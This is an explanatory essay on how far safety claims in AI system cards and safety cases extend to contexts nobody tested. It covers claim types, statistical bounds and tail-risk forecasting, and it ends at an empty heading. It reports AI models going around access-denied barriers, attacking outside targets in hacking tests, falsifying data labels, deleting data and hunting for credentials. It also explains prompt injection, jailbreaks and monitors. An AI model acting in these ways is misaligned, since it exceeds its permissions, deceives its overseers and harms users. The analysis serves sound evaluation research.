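# What an AI safety claim made at release says about contexts nobody has tested

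## Background: system cards, safety cases and what a model's context contains

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a document about the model's safety. The most common kind is a system card, which reports the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. A safety case is rarer and more demanding. In it, the developer argues step by step from the evidence to the conclusion that its system is safe enough for a stated operational context. Both rely on a finite set of tests, most of which the developer runs before release. After release, people give the model text that no tester wrote, including longer documents and conversations, content from new products, and sometimes wording chosen to make the model fail. Whether the published claim still holds for this text depends on what the developer claimed and on how a language model uses the text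 it receives.

### What a context contains

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. The model's output y is thus drawn from a distribution p(y | θ, c), where θ is the weights, the numbers that are set in training and normally stay fixed after release, and c is the context, everything the model conditions on when it produces the output. A developer releases a single θ, which is then used with a separate c in each call to the model.

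*Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares the context to a working memory, separate from the text the model was trained on. The model's response is also part of the context, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

The user's message is often a small part of a model's context. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) divides the context into system instructions, outside knowledge, tool definitions, memory, the current state of the user or the surrounding system, and the user's immediate request. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) also includes earlier turns of the conversation and untrusted content from users or tools. Different people control these parts, and some of them don't know who the user is.

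| Part of the context | What it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the conversation | The company that runs the product |
| User turns | Questions, instructions, pasted text | The user |
| The model's earlier replies | Its own side of the conversation so far | Nobody directly; they follow from the rest of the context, with some chance involved |
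| Documents | Uploaded files, retrieved passages, web pages | Whoever wrote them |
| Tool definitions and results | Descriptions of the tools the model may use, and what those tools return | The product's builder for the definitions; for the results, whoever runs the website, database or program at the other end |
| Stored memory | Notes that carry over from earlier sessions | The product and the model, and sometimes the user |

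Users don't see much of this context. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent (a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results), lists what the product loads automatically. The list includes up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of stored memory, the working directory and operating system, recent code changes, and the names of available tools. Some of these items are marked as hidden. Two programmers who type the same request on different machines therefore send the model different contexts.

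An agent's context also keeps changing while the agent works. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one system in which a component gathers material for the next call to the model and another compresses it to fit a token budget. The model then reasons and uses its tools, the results go back into storage, and a separate memory component keeps whatever seems worth learning from. Context can change in ordinary chat too, by a simpler process. Anthropic notes that a chat interface can manage context on a "first in, first out" basis, so the oldest turns drop out as new ones arrive. Someone who had read everything a user typed therefore could not be sure what was in the model's context at the eightieth turn.

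A tester who sends only single questions never sees how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. If the model makes a mistake or a concession in its third reply, that reply becomes part of the input to the fourth and stays in the input until something removes it.

Divided control also makes two kinds of attack possible. A jailbreak is input by which an adversarial user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse or set up safeguards to block. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone places in content the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect it from its user's task. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, and the attacker need not know who that is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction, which an attacker can send to a thousand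 people at once to reach those who have an agent reading their mail.

### One set of weights, several configurations

Customers use a model in a particular configuration, which consists of the weights together with a given system prompt, tools, settings and safeguards. The same model can behave differently in different configurations. A safeguard is a protection around the model, such as a classifier that flags dangerous requests, a monitor that reviews what the model did, or a rule about who gets access. A deployment surface is the product or interface through which someone reaches the model, such as a chat site, a coding agent, a browser agent, or an API, which other companies' software uses to call the model.

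Anthropic's release announcement of November 9, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two separately named products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos is available to organizations that apply to use it for work in those fields.

Fable 5.2 alone reaches people by many routes. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists five subscription plans, the company's own developer platform, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. API customers write the system prompt and choose the tools. The safeguards can also send a question to a different model. In most of Anthropic's applications, a query that the cybersecurity safeguards flag goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and one that the biology safeguards flag goes to Claude Opus 5. API customers have to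 set up this fallback themselves.

Other developers also build protection outside the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes adding a monitor for misaligned behavior to all external use of the model that involves tools. The monitor requires significant computing power, but OpenAI still regards it as a further layer and the model's own alignment as the main protection.

A test result therefore applies to the configuration tested, and extending it to another configuration requires an argument. For the September card, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's weights on the same harmful requests in two setups. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% on the API with no system prompt and 99.53% on the chat site claude.ai with a near-final version of its system prompt. Both setups left out further safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, such as real-time probes, so neither exactly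 matched the released product. Anthropic says so, and each section of the card names the configuration tested, but a single number quoted for "Fable 5.1" omits that information.

### From model cards to system cards

The system card descends from a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with such a record, one to two pages long. The proposal was a response to failures that came to light only after systems were in use. In one of the paper's examples, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Developers had released these products with very little information about where they worked,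 so the people affected had to discover the errors themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues' model card has nine sections, running from basic details of the model through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. They also asked developers to break the results down by group and by condition, because a model with a good average result can still fail often for some people.

The section on intended use has fields for primary intended uses, primary intended users, and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues based the last field on warning labels on food and toys and disclaimers in electronics datasheets. One of their sample entries, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", sets a minimum context length, which users can check before relying on the model.

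The two worked examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Developers of tools like these can say fairly exactly what counts as a proper input. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still includes all three fields, along with a question for the developer about whether the model serves specific tasks or is a general-purpose tool. The out-of-scope field is much harder to fill in for a general-purpose tool, because the tool is marketed as usable for almost anything.

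Today's system cards are much longer. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the June 2026 card for an earlier pair of Anthropic models in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, said it was 319 pages long and that he had skipped parts of it. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment, the model's own welfare, and capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and used outside testers for some.

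Despite that length, its table of contents has no section on intended or out-of-scope use. The nearest thing is a short passage that points to Anthropic's Usage Policy, which lists prohibited uses and requirements for high-risk ones. The policy restricts what users may do, whereas the old field in the model card described uses the developer had not built the model for. Summarizing a very long contract is a permitted use whether or not anyone has tested the model on contracts of that length.

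System cards can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated June 9 and has a changelog from June 11. The company corrected wrong model names on several figures and a misreported test setting. These corrections were small, but they mean that identifying a claim in a system card requires the card's version as well as its date.

### The safety case

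A system card is largely a collection of results with the developer's judgments attached, whereas a safety case has to be an argument. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, require it to establish that the system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it, with explicit reasoning that ties the evidence to that conclusion. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer has to explain why following good practice or running the best available tests makes the risk acceptable, not just show that it did these things.

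*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. Aviation and defense also use them. Regulators had previously written detailed design rules and checked for compliance. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the company, which knows its own system best, has to show that it has met the goal. This approach appeals for AI largely because the technology changes faster than anyone can write rules for it.

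Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components, which they illustrate with a sketch for a model that anyone with a free online account can use:

- The objectives say what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths has to stay below one in ten million.
- The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objectives. The sketch argues from inability: the model could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to, because it stays below a series of capability limits.
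- The evidence supports each claim. Here it includes evaluation results, reports from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it), and expert advice on where the capability limits should lie.
- The scope gives the conditions under which the argument is valid, such as who has access, which safeguards are running, and how far the model may improve before the developer has to write a new case.

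They do not claim that such a case would be sound even for models of the near future. The method also has a mixed record in the industries it came from. Habli and colleagues, who favor it, acknowledge that it can become a paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. They also report critics' complaint that there is no robust evidence that it works, and say that industries adopt it because it looks reasonable. Buhl and colleagues add that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, which is weaker support than accident statistics would be.

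Safety cases for AI are also difficult because the science is young. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those available then, and set out to produce partial sketches.

### Writing before release about contexts that come after

The definition of a safety case that most of this literature quotes comes from British defense procurement, and it ties the case to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". An engineer writing a safety case for a reactor knows the site, the staff and the fuel. Habli and colleagues observe that work on safety cases for the most advanced AI models has mostly assessed a model's capabilities in isolation from any particular deployment. They want the argument about the model to be part of a larger argument about the whole system and its setting.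 Buhl and colleagues instead interpret "operational context" broadly, and expect that it will often be widespread deployment to many users who can use the system in open-ended ways. That accurately describes how companies sell these models, but it also means that the scope, which was supposed to limit the claim, may exclude very little.

Nobody can test every context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible contexts of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish that no one will ever send, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. For one evaluation in its September card, Anthropic ran 122 prompts ten times each, covering harmful and legitimate security requests to Claude Code.

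Anthropic ran the evaluations in that card before it released the model, and its tests of the chat site used a system prompt that was not quite final. Most of the system prompts that other companies would write for the model did not exist yet, and neither did most of the conversations its users would have or the memories its agents would store. A card's claims about those contexts are therefore inferences from the ones the developer tested.

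## The kinds of statement a safety claim can be

Nobody could check the statement "Claude Fable 5.1 is safe". It leaves open which product it covers, what counts as unsafe, and how often the model may fail. Rushby (2024), in a summary of a method for writing assurance cases (the wider family to which safety cases belong), requires claims to be precise statements about a system and its environment. They may be probabilistic, for example that a system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. A claim about a language model reaches that precision when it fixes five things:

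- the configuration it is about
- the property, meaning what the output must or must not be, and who judges it
- the set of contexts in which the property has to hold
- the quantifier, meaning whether the claim covers every context in the set, the average over them, or only what a search turned up
- the period for which the claim holds

### Changing one part at a time

Anthropic's September card reports that no prompt injection succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios. The configuration was Fable 5.1 in the agent product Claude Cowork with "auto mode" turned on. This mode is a set of safeguards that check what the model reads and what it is about to do. The property was that the agent did not carry out the injected instruction, and a program in each environment checked whether it did. The contexts were the 110 environments, with ten attempts in each, using attacks from earlier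 testing against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The quantifier was "none found" in 1,100 attempts, and the period was the testing before release.

With the safeguards turned off and nothing else changed, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeed, or 2.64%. No customer has this configuration, because Cowork always runs some of the safeguards. The 29 successes fell in 10 of the 110 scenarios, so the same runs also show that ten tries were enough to break 9% of scenarios. The 2.64% figure is more useful for a user who meets a single attack, and the 9% figure for a company whose attacker can keep trying.

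Anthropic also checked the successful attacks by hand and found them only in low-severity scenarios. If the property tested had been "no severe harm results" instead of "the agent ignores the injection", the test would have found no failures even without safeguards. Testing in different contexts could have revealed more failures. The attackers in this test did not adapt to Fable 5.1, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

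Developers leave the period unstated more often than any other part of a claim. Under the ISO/IEC 17029 definition, as reproduced by the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, a claim can describe a point in time or cover a period. Test results in a system card describe a point in time, while the sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch covers a period, because it includes a margin for one year's expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model.

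### Five kinds of claim

Let f(c) be the probability that a configuration's output lacks the required property when the context is c. It is a probability because the same context can produce a good reply one time and a bad one the next. Most safety claims in system cards fall into five kinds.

| Kind | What it states | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | f(c) = 0 for every context c in the set | A single failure in any context in the set |
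| Average-case | The mean of f(c), over contexts drawn from a stated distribution, is at most r | A true mean above r; one failure is not enough |
| Comparative | The mean of f(c) is lower for the new model than for a named older one, on the same distribution | The older model doing as well or better on that distribution |
| No-failure-found | A search of stated effort turned up no failure of a stated kind | A failure that the search did turn up, or a smaller search than the one stated |
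| Inability | No way of using the model, within stated limits, gets it to do a given harmful task | One success at the task within those limits |

A weaker worst-case claim replaces zero with a small number ε, so that f(c) ≤ ε in every context. To refute it, a critic has to run the same context many times and show that the failure rate exceeds ε, because one failure isn't enough.

Neither Anthropic's card nor OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a general worst-case claim about the model's behavior. OpenAI thinks any model built with deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without redesign. Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. OpenAI's card does use the term "worst-case" for a test in which an automated attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The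 result is still a rate, the share of cases in which the model held out against n particular attempts. It doesn't cover attempt n + 1, or attackers unlike the ones OpenAI used.

OpenAI's clearest average-case claim comes from a simulated deployment. The company took 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had Astra produce a new final turn. A monitor flagged 34 of these turns (0.063%) for behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The claim would still be true if Astra deleted one customer's data, because it allows for a few failures and the customer's task was not in OpenAI's sample. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use more than as a measure of safety outside the company. The count also excludes any misbehavior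 that the monitor missed.

Comparative claims are common in both cards. OpenAI describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", one of its earlier models. Such a claim can be true even if both models fail often. In one test, set in various professional work environments, the models ran into barriers such as access-denied errors. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, though Astra's attempts were mostly in low-stakes situations. "Better aligned" also combines many properties that need not improve together. In the simulated deployment, Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials. Anthropic reports that on overall misaligned behavior, Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5, so whether it is "safer than the last model" depends on which of the two it is compared with.

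Anthropic's statement that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 is a no-failure-found claim. It does not claim that no such jailbreak exists, which would be a worst-case claim. If someone discovered one in October, the September statement would still accurately report what Anthropic knew when it wrote the card, but nobody could rely on it any longer. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard people looked and what they would have counted. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts. To be "critical" on Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak must, among other things, be easy to find and work across many tasks, so less severe jailbreaks may exist even if the statement is true.

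A claim that no failure was found also applies only to the search it describes. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organizations identified no jailbreak that met its criteria. It also reports that its own searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and that it then added mitigations for them. Both reports can be true, but a reader who saw only the first would get a more favorable impression.

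Another zero in OpenAI's card comes from very hard hacking exercises in which the testers planted tempting targets outside the assignment. Sol mounted substantial attacks on these targets in 55.4% of cases at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, and another result in the same card shows that it clearly doesn't hold in a fairly similar set of contexts. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 after AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so its behavior on real systems could differ.

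Inability claims concern what the model can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Anthropic has determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its "CB-2" threshold, which a model would reach if it could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has determined that Astra falls below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Like a worst-case claim, an inability claim covers every way of prompting and equipping the model within its scope, including ways the testers did not think of. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations give only a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, more training or longer runs could bring out more. A model that fails a test may therefore still have the ability, because the testers may have gone about it the wrong way. Refusals can also hide an ability, so both companies run some of these tests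 on "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the usual training to refuse.

Some inability claims depend on safeguards. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no uplift on cybersecurity tasks compared with the older Claude Opus 4.8. The same weights, released as Mythos 5.1, had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. The Fable claim holds because classifiers fired consistently on the cyber capability tests and, on most interfaces, send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. A jailbreak that got past the classifiers and drew out the stronger model's skills would make this claim false, but it would not affect the CB-2 claim, which is about the model itself.

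### The self-harm results for Fable 5.1

Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm produced four headline figures for the same model weights. None of the tests included the additional safeguards the company uses in production.

| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn: share of harmless responses | 99.30% (± 0.34%) | 100% |
| Multi-turn: share of conversations appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14%) | 94% (± 7%) |

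The 99.30% figure is an average-case claim about isolated messages. Anthropic gave the model prompts that might indicate risk, in several languages and with nothing before them in the context, and counted how often the response did not facilitate harm. On prompts like these, the model gave a harmful response about seven times in a thousand. The test did not measure what the model does after an hour of conversation with the same person. The figure also does not estimate how often real users receive harmful replies, because the prompts are not a random sample of what people send.

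For the multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts wrote specifications of a simulated user, with a persona, objectives and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then played that user in conversations with Fable 5.1. A conversation counted as a success only if Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout, judged against a rubric written for this risk area. The 60% figure means that Fable 5.1 met this standard in about three in five of these simulated conversations when it had no system prompt. The margin of error runs from 46% to 74%, roughly what a test of fifty conversations would give.

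It does not mean that the model encouraged self-harm in the other 40%. Anthropic's reviewers describe milder recurring weaknesses. The model tended to implicitly validate self-harm as a way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief, and sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help. These statements always appeared in responses that also discouraged self-harm and directed the person to human support, but Anthropic still considers them undesirable.

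The 39-point difference between 99.30 and 60 doesn't measure how much less safe the model is in long conversations. One reason is that a conversation passes only if every reply is acceptable, so longer conversations fail more often even when no single reply is riskier. If every reply had a 99.3% chance of being acceptable, regardless of what came before, a conversation with ten replies would pass 93% of the time (0.993^10), and one with 73 replies about 60% of the time.

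The property and the contexts also differ. "Did not facilitate the harm" is a lower standard than "behaved appropriately", and a reply that gently agrees that cutting brings relief might meet the first and fail the second. The simulated users had objectives and tactics that a single message can only partly convey. The length of the conversation may well contribute to the drop, and Anthropic's reviewers observed in several risk areas that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. But to measure the effect of length alone, a tester would have to place the same request after different amounts of neutral conversation and grade every reply by the same standard.

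The step from 60% to 94% is easier to interpret. The metric is the same, and the main difference is that the model on claude.ai ran with the site's near-final system prompt. The two ranges do not overlap, so the prompt very probably helped. Before launch, Anthropic had added language to that prompt to address weaknesses its reviewers saw. If the final score comes from the same scenarios that prompted the additions, it may be somewhat too high. Even if it is accurate, the 94% applies only to claude.ai. A companion app that another company builds on the API uses neither the bare model that scored 60% nor Anthropic's system prompt, so neither figure covers it.

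Comparisons with other models are weak because their ranges overlap with Fable 5.1's. Claude Mythos 5 scored 54% (± 14%) on the API and Claude Opus 5 scored 69% (± 9%). Readers also can't compare Fable 5.1's 60% with the 84% it scored on multi-turn child safety tests, because each area has its own rubric, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas.

### Literal findings and what a release implies

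Each of these figures is a modest statement when read literally, and readers disagree about whether a developer says anything more by publishing them alongside a product. Some hold that the developer asserts only that the tests produced certain numbers in certain configurations, and that anyone who concludes the model is safe has added that conclusion themselves. Others hold that a company that offers a chatbot to the public thereby tells people it is safe enough in ordinary use, whatever caveats appear deep in the system card.

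The literal view has the advantage that its claims can be checked. Developers also write as if they expected a literal reading. OpenAI revised its card on September 9, six days after publication, to expand on the limits of its alignment tests, including that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. But the caveat also suggests that some people don't read the claims literally, since a developer has little reason to warn against an inference that nobody draws.

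Even on a literal reading, the developers assert some conclusions about safety in the cards, as well as reporting findings. OpenAI says its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for Astra's public launch. Anthropic's overall assessment is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment of its models "remains low". That rating is a judgment, not a measured rate. In August Anthropic had raised it from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents made the company less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low". These conclusions mostly concern severe or catastrophic harm, and don't extend to whether the model is safe enough for a distressed teenager.

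By releasing a model, a company arguably implies that it is safe enough for ordinary use. Both companies decide partly on safety grounds whether to open access to a model. Anthropic, for example, gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards are looser than Fable's. If a company holds a model back because it judges open access too dangerous, then opening access implies that it no longer sees that danger or never did. A company would seem to contradict itself if it sold a consumer chatbot while announcing that it considered the product too dangerous for consumers.

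That argument shows only that release implies a judgment by the developer, which can be sincere and still wrong. The judgment might also be that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that holding back would achieve little while competitors release similar models, and neither amounts to "safe enough". The implied claim is also vague, because nobody has listed the contexts that count as "ordinary use" or stated the failure rate that counts as "safe enough". Under the ISO definition, a claim must be clearly identifiable and capable of consistent evaluation, and the implied claim is neither. After a bad incident, critics could say that the incident refuted the claim, the developer could say that the failure rate was still acceptable, and no agreed test would settle the dispute. A safety case would have to specify both the contexts and the rate, because it has to state what "safe enough" means.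 OpenAI's determination rests on an internal safeguards report, of which the public gets a summary.

A release is best read as implying an average-case claim that the developer judges failures in ordinary use to be acceptably rare or mild on the surfaces where it offers the model. The literal findings are evidence for that claim but can't replace it. A developer can narrow the claim by attaching conditions. For self-harm, Anthropic encourages developers on the API to apply safeguards comparable to those on claude.ai wherever users may be in distress. The implied claim for claude.ai, where consumers get the finished product, doesn't carry that condition, and the 94% is part of the evidence for it. For the API, the claim covers only customers who follow the advice, and the card has no figure for how the model performs in their products.

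## What tests can show about untested contexts

A system card describes what a model did in the contexts its developer tested, but readers also want to know what it will do in others. Pollsters face a similar problem when they estimate a country's opinion from a few thousand interviews, and their method works if they choose people at random from the whole country. Testers would likewise have to choose contexts at random from those in which the model will be used. Very few safety tests do this, and even one that did could still miss many failures.

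### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers draw n contexts independently from a distribution P, run the model once in each, and see no failures. Let p be the failure rate under P, meaning the average of f(c) over contexts from P. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a clean result unlikely, and statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives solves

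(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. So n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, a result known as the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, over 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
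| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

A model that fails once in a million conversations would pass a 3,000-conversation test 99.7% of the time. If people had 100 million conversations a day with it, it would fail about 100 times a day.

OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. For this second set of runs, the rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on the rate of falsification, which applies to that task with that explanation in the prompt.

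The 3/n bound on the failure rate is too low if the n tests are not independent. Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 recorded no failures in 1,100 attempts, which would give a bound of 0.27%. But the attempts covered only 110 scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. Counting scenarios instead of attempts raises the bound to about 2.7%. The bound is also too low if the grader misses failures. If the grader catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so missing half the failures doubles it.

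A clean result also shows little about any single context, because the model may fail there only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models without a jailbreak. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave a single reply to each, always choosing its likeliest next token. Over 10,000 sampled replies per question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the questions. Most of the questions that a single test would have recorded as safe therefore had a small but nonzero chance of a harmful reply.

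### When deployment contexts follow another distribution

Let Q be the distribution of contexts in deployment. The failure rate under Q is the sum of Q(c) f(c) over all contexts. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(c) gives

Σ Q(c) f(c) = Σ P(c) · [Q(c)/P(c)] · f(c) ≤ M · Σ P(c) f(c)

where M is the largest value that Q(c)/P(c) takes. So if no context is more than M times likelier in deployment than in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most M times the rate in testing. Suppose long conversations make up 1% of the tests and half of real use. Then M is at least 50, and the bound from 3,000 clean tests goes from 0.1% to 5% or more.

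The division only works if P(c) is above zero wherever Q(c) is. Angell and colleagues need the same condition when they use this reweighting to estimate the probability of rare outputs. If a share ε of deployment contexts could never have come up in testing, the best available bound is Mp + ε, where M now covers only the remaining contexts. The bound includes all of ε because the tests are consistent with the model failing in every context they could not have included. When ε is large or unknown, there is no useful bound.

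Taken literally, this rules out most test suites. A fixed list of 122 prompts gives zero probability to every other context, so ε is close to 1. Testers can reply that the process behind their list could have produced other prompts, and treat that process as P. Even then, nobody can calculate Q(c)/P(c) for whole contexts. In practice, people compare broad features such as length, language or product, and assume that test contexts resemble real ones with the same features. That assumption fails badly against an attacker, who can pick contexts that make the model fail.

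The bound describes the worst case, and the true rate may barely move. If the model's failures are unrelated to the differences between P and Q, the shift is harmless. Mechanical engineers can often argue that a change in conditions is harmless, because a bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this argument doesn't carry over to software, because programs fail on specific and non-obvious combinations of events, and no single stress factor predicts when. They wrote that nobody at the time could use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, or even say how to measure the stress that an environment puts on a program.

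Language models can be just as discontinuous. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful questions 25 times each, without designing the rewordings as attacks. The rewordings kept roughly the same meaning but shifted the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. This comparison is extreme because it uses the worst of 25 rewordings. Still, some users would have asked the question that way, and a tester who tried only the original would have underestimated their chance of getting a harmful reply by a factor of about 200,000.

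### The limits of reliability testing

Safety engineers ran into the statistical limits of failure-free tests long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because it leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they concluded that no available method could show that a complex program meets the requirement.

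In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long the testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

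Fixing the faults found in testing brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Early on, engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures, so later work goes into faults that rarely appear. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the program. A developer who retrains a model after red-teaming has the same problem, because the earlier clean results came from the earlier weights.

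Some of these difficulties are less severe for language models. A company can run thousands of copies at once, and few of its safety claims require a failure rate as low as one in a billion. A large developer could run three million test conversations. But somebody has to judge the replies, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A developer also can't test contexts that will arise from products and habits of use that don't exist yet, however much computing power it has.

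### Forecasting failures too rare to see

We can learn more from a small test by recording how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's "elicitation probability", which is f(c) for a single behavior. If two queries both pass, but one has a failure probability of one in a billion and the other one in a hundred, the second is a warning that a pass/fail record would miss.

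The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log f). In the tail, under conditions they argue are plausible here, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line. If ψ_n is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

log(1/n) = aψ_n + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to much larger n. From 900 queries it could forecast the worst query among 90,000, and for misuse 86% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. That is coarse, but much better than the rule of three can do with a test of 900 queries that finds no failures. When the forecasts missed, they were more often too high than too low. Across the misuse experiments they were too low 34% of the time, compared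 with 72% for a simpler method.

A line through ten points depends heavily on which ten queries the testers drew. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. The larger limitation is that they assume test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Their method therefore addresses the small sample but not the difference between the two distributions, P and Q.

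The same is true of most of the work that followed. Jones and colleagues had mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful output to save computing power, while Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful output. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample from that version, and reweight the results to correct for the change. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the weights, which outside testers of commercial models don't have. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a related technique on benchmarks where nearly every answer is correct, and finds that models with over 99.9% accuracy still have failure rates that differ by a factor of up to 2.4.

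Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, calculate the probability of rare events in stages. They estimate how often the output is somewhat bad, then how often it is worse given that it is somewhat bad, and multiply the results. The method doesn't require the model's weights and works with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn against reading the probabilities as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. Extrapolation itself is also in some doubt. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns of false positives when researchers estimate the shape of a tail, and proposes checks of fit and stability that none of the earlier studies it reviews had run as a preregistered set.

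### Simulating the deployment

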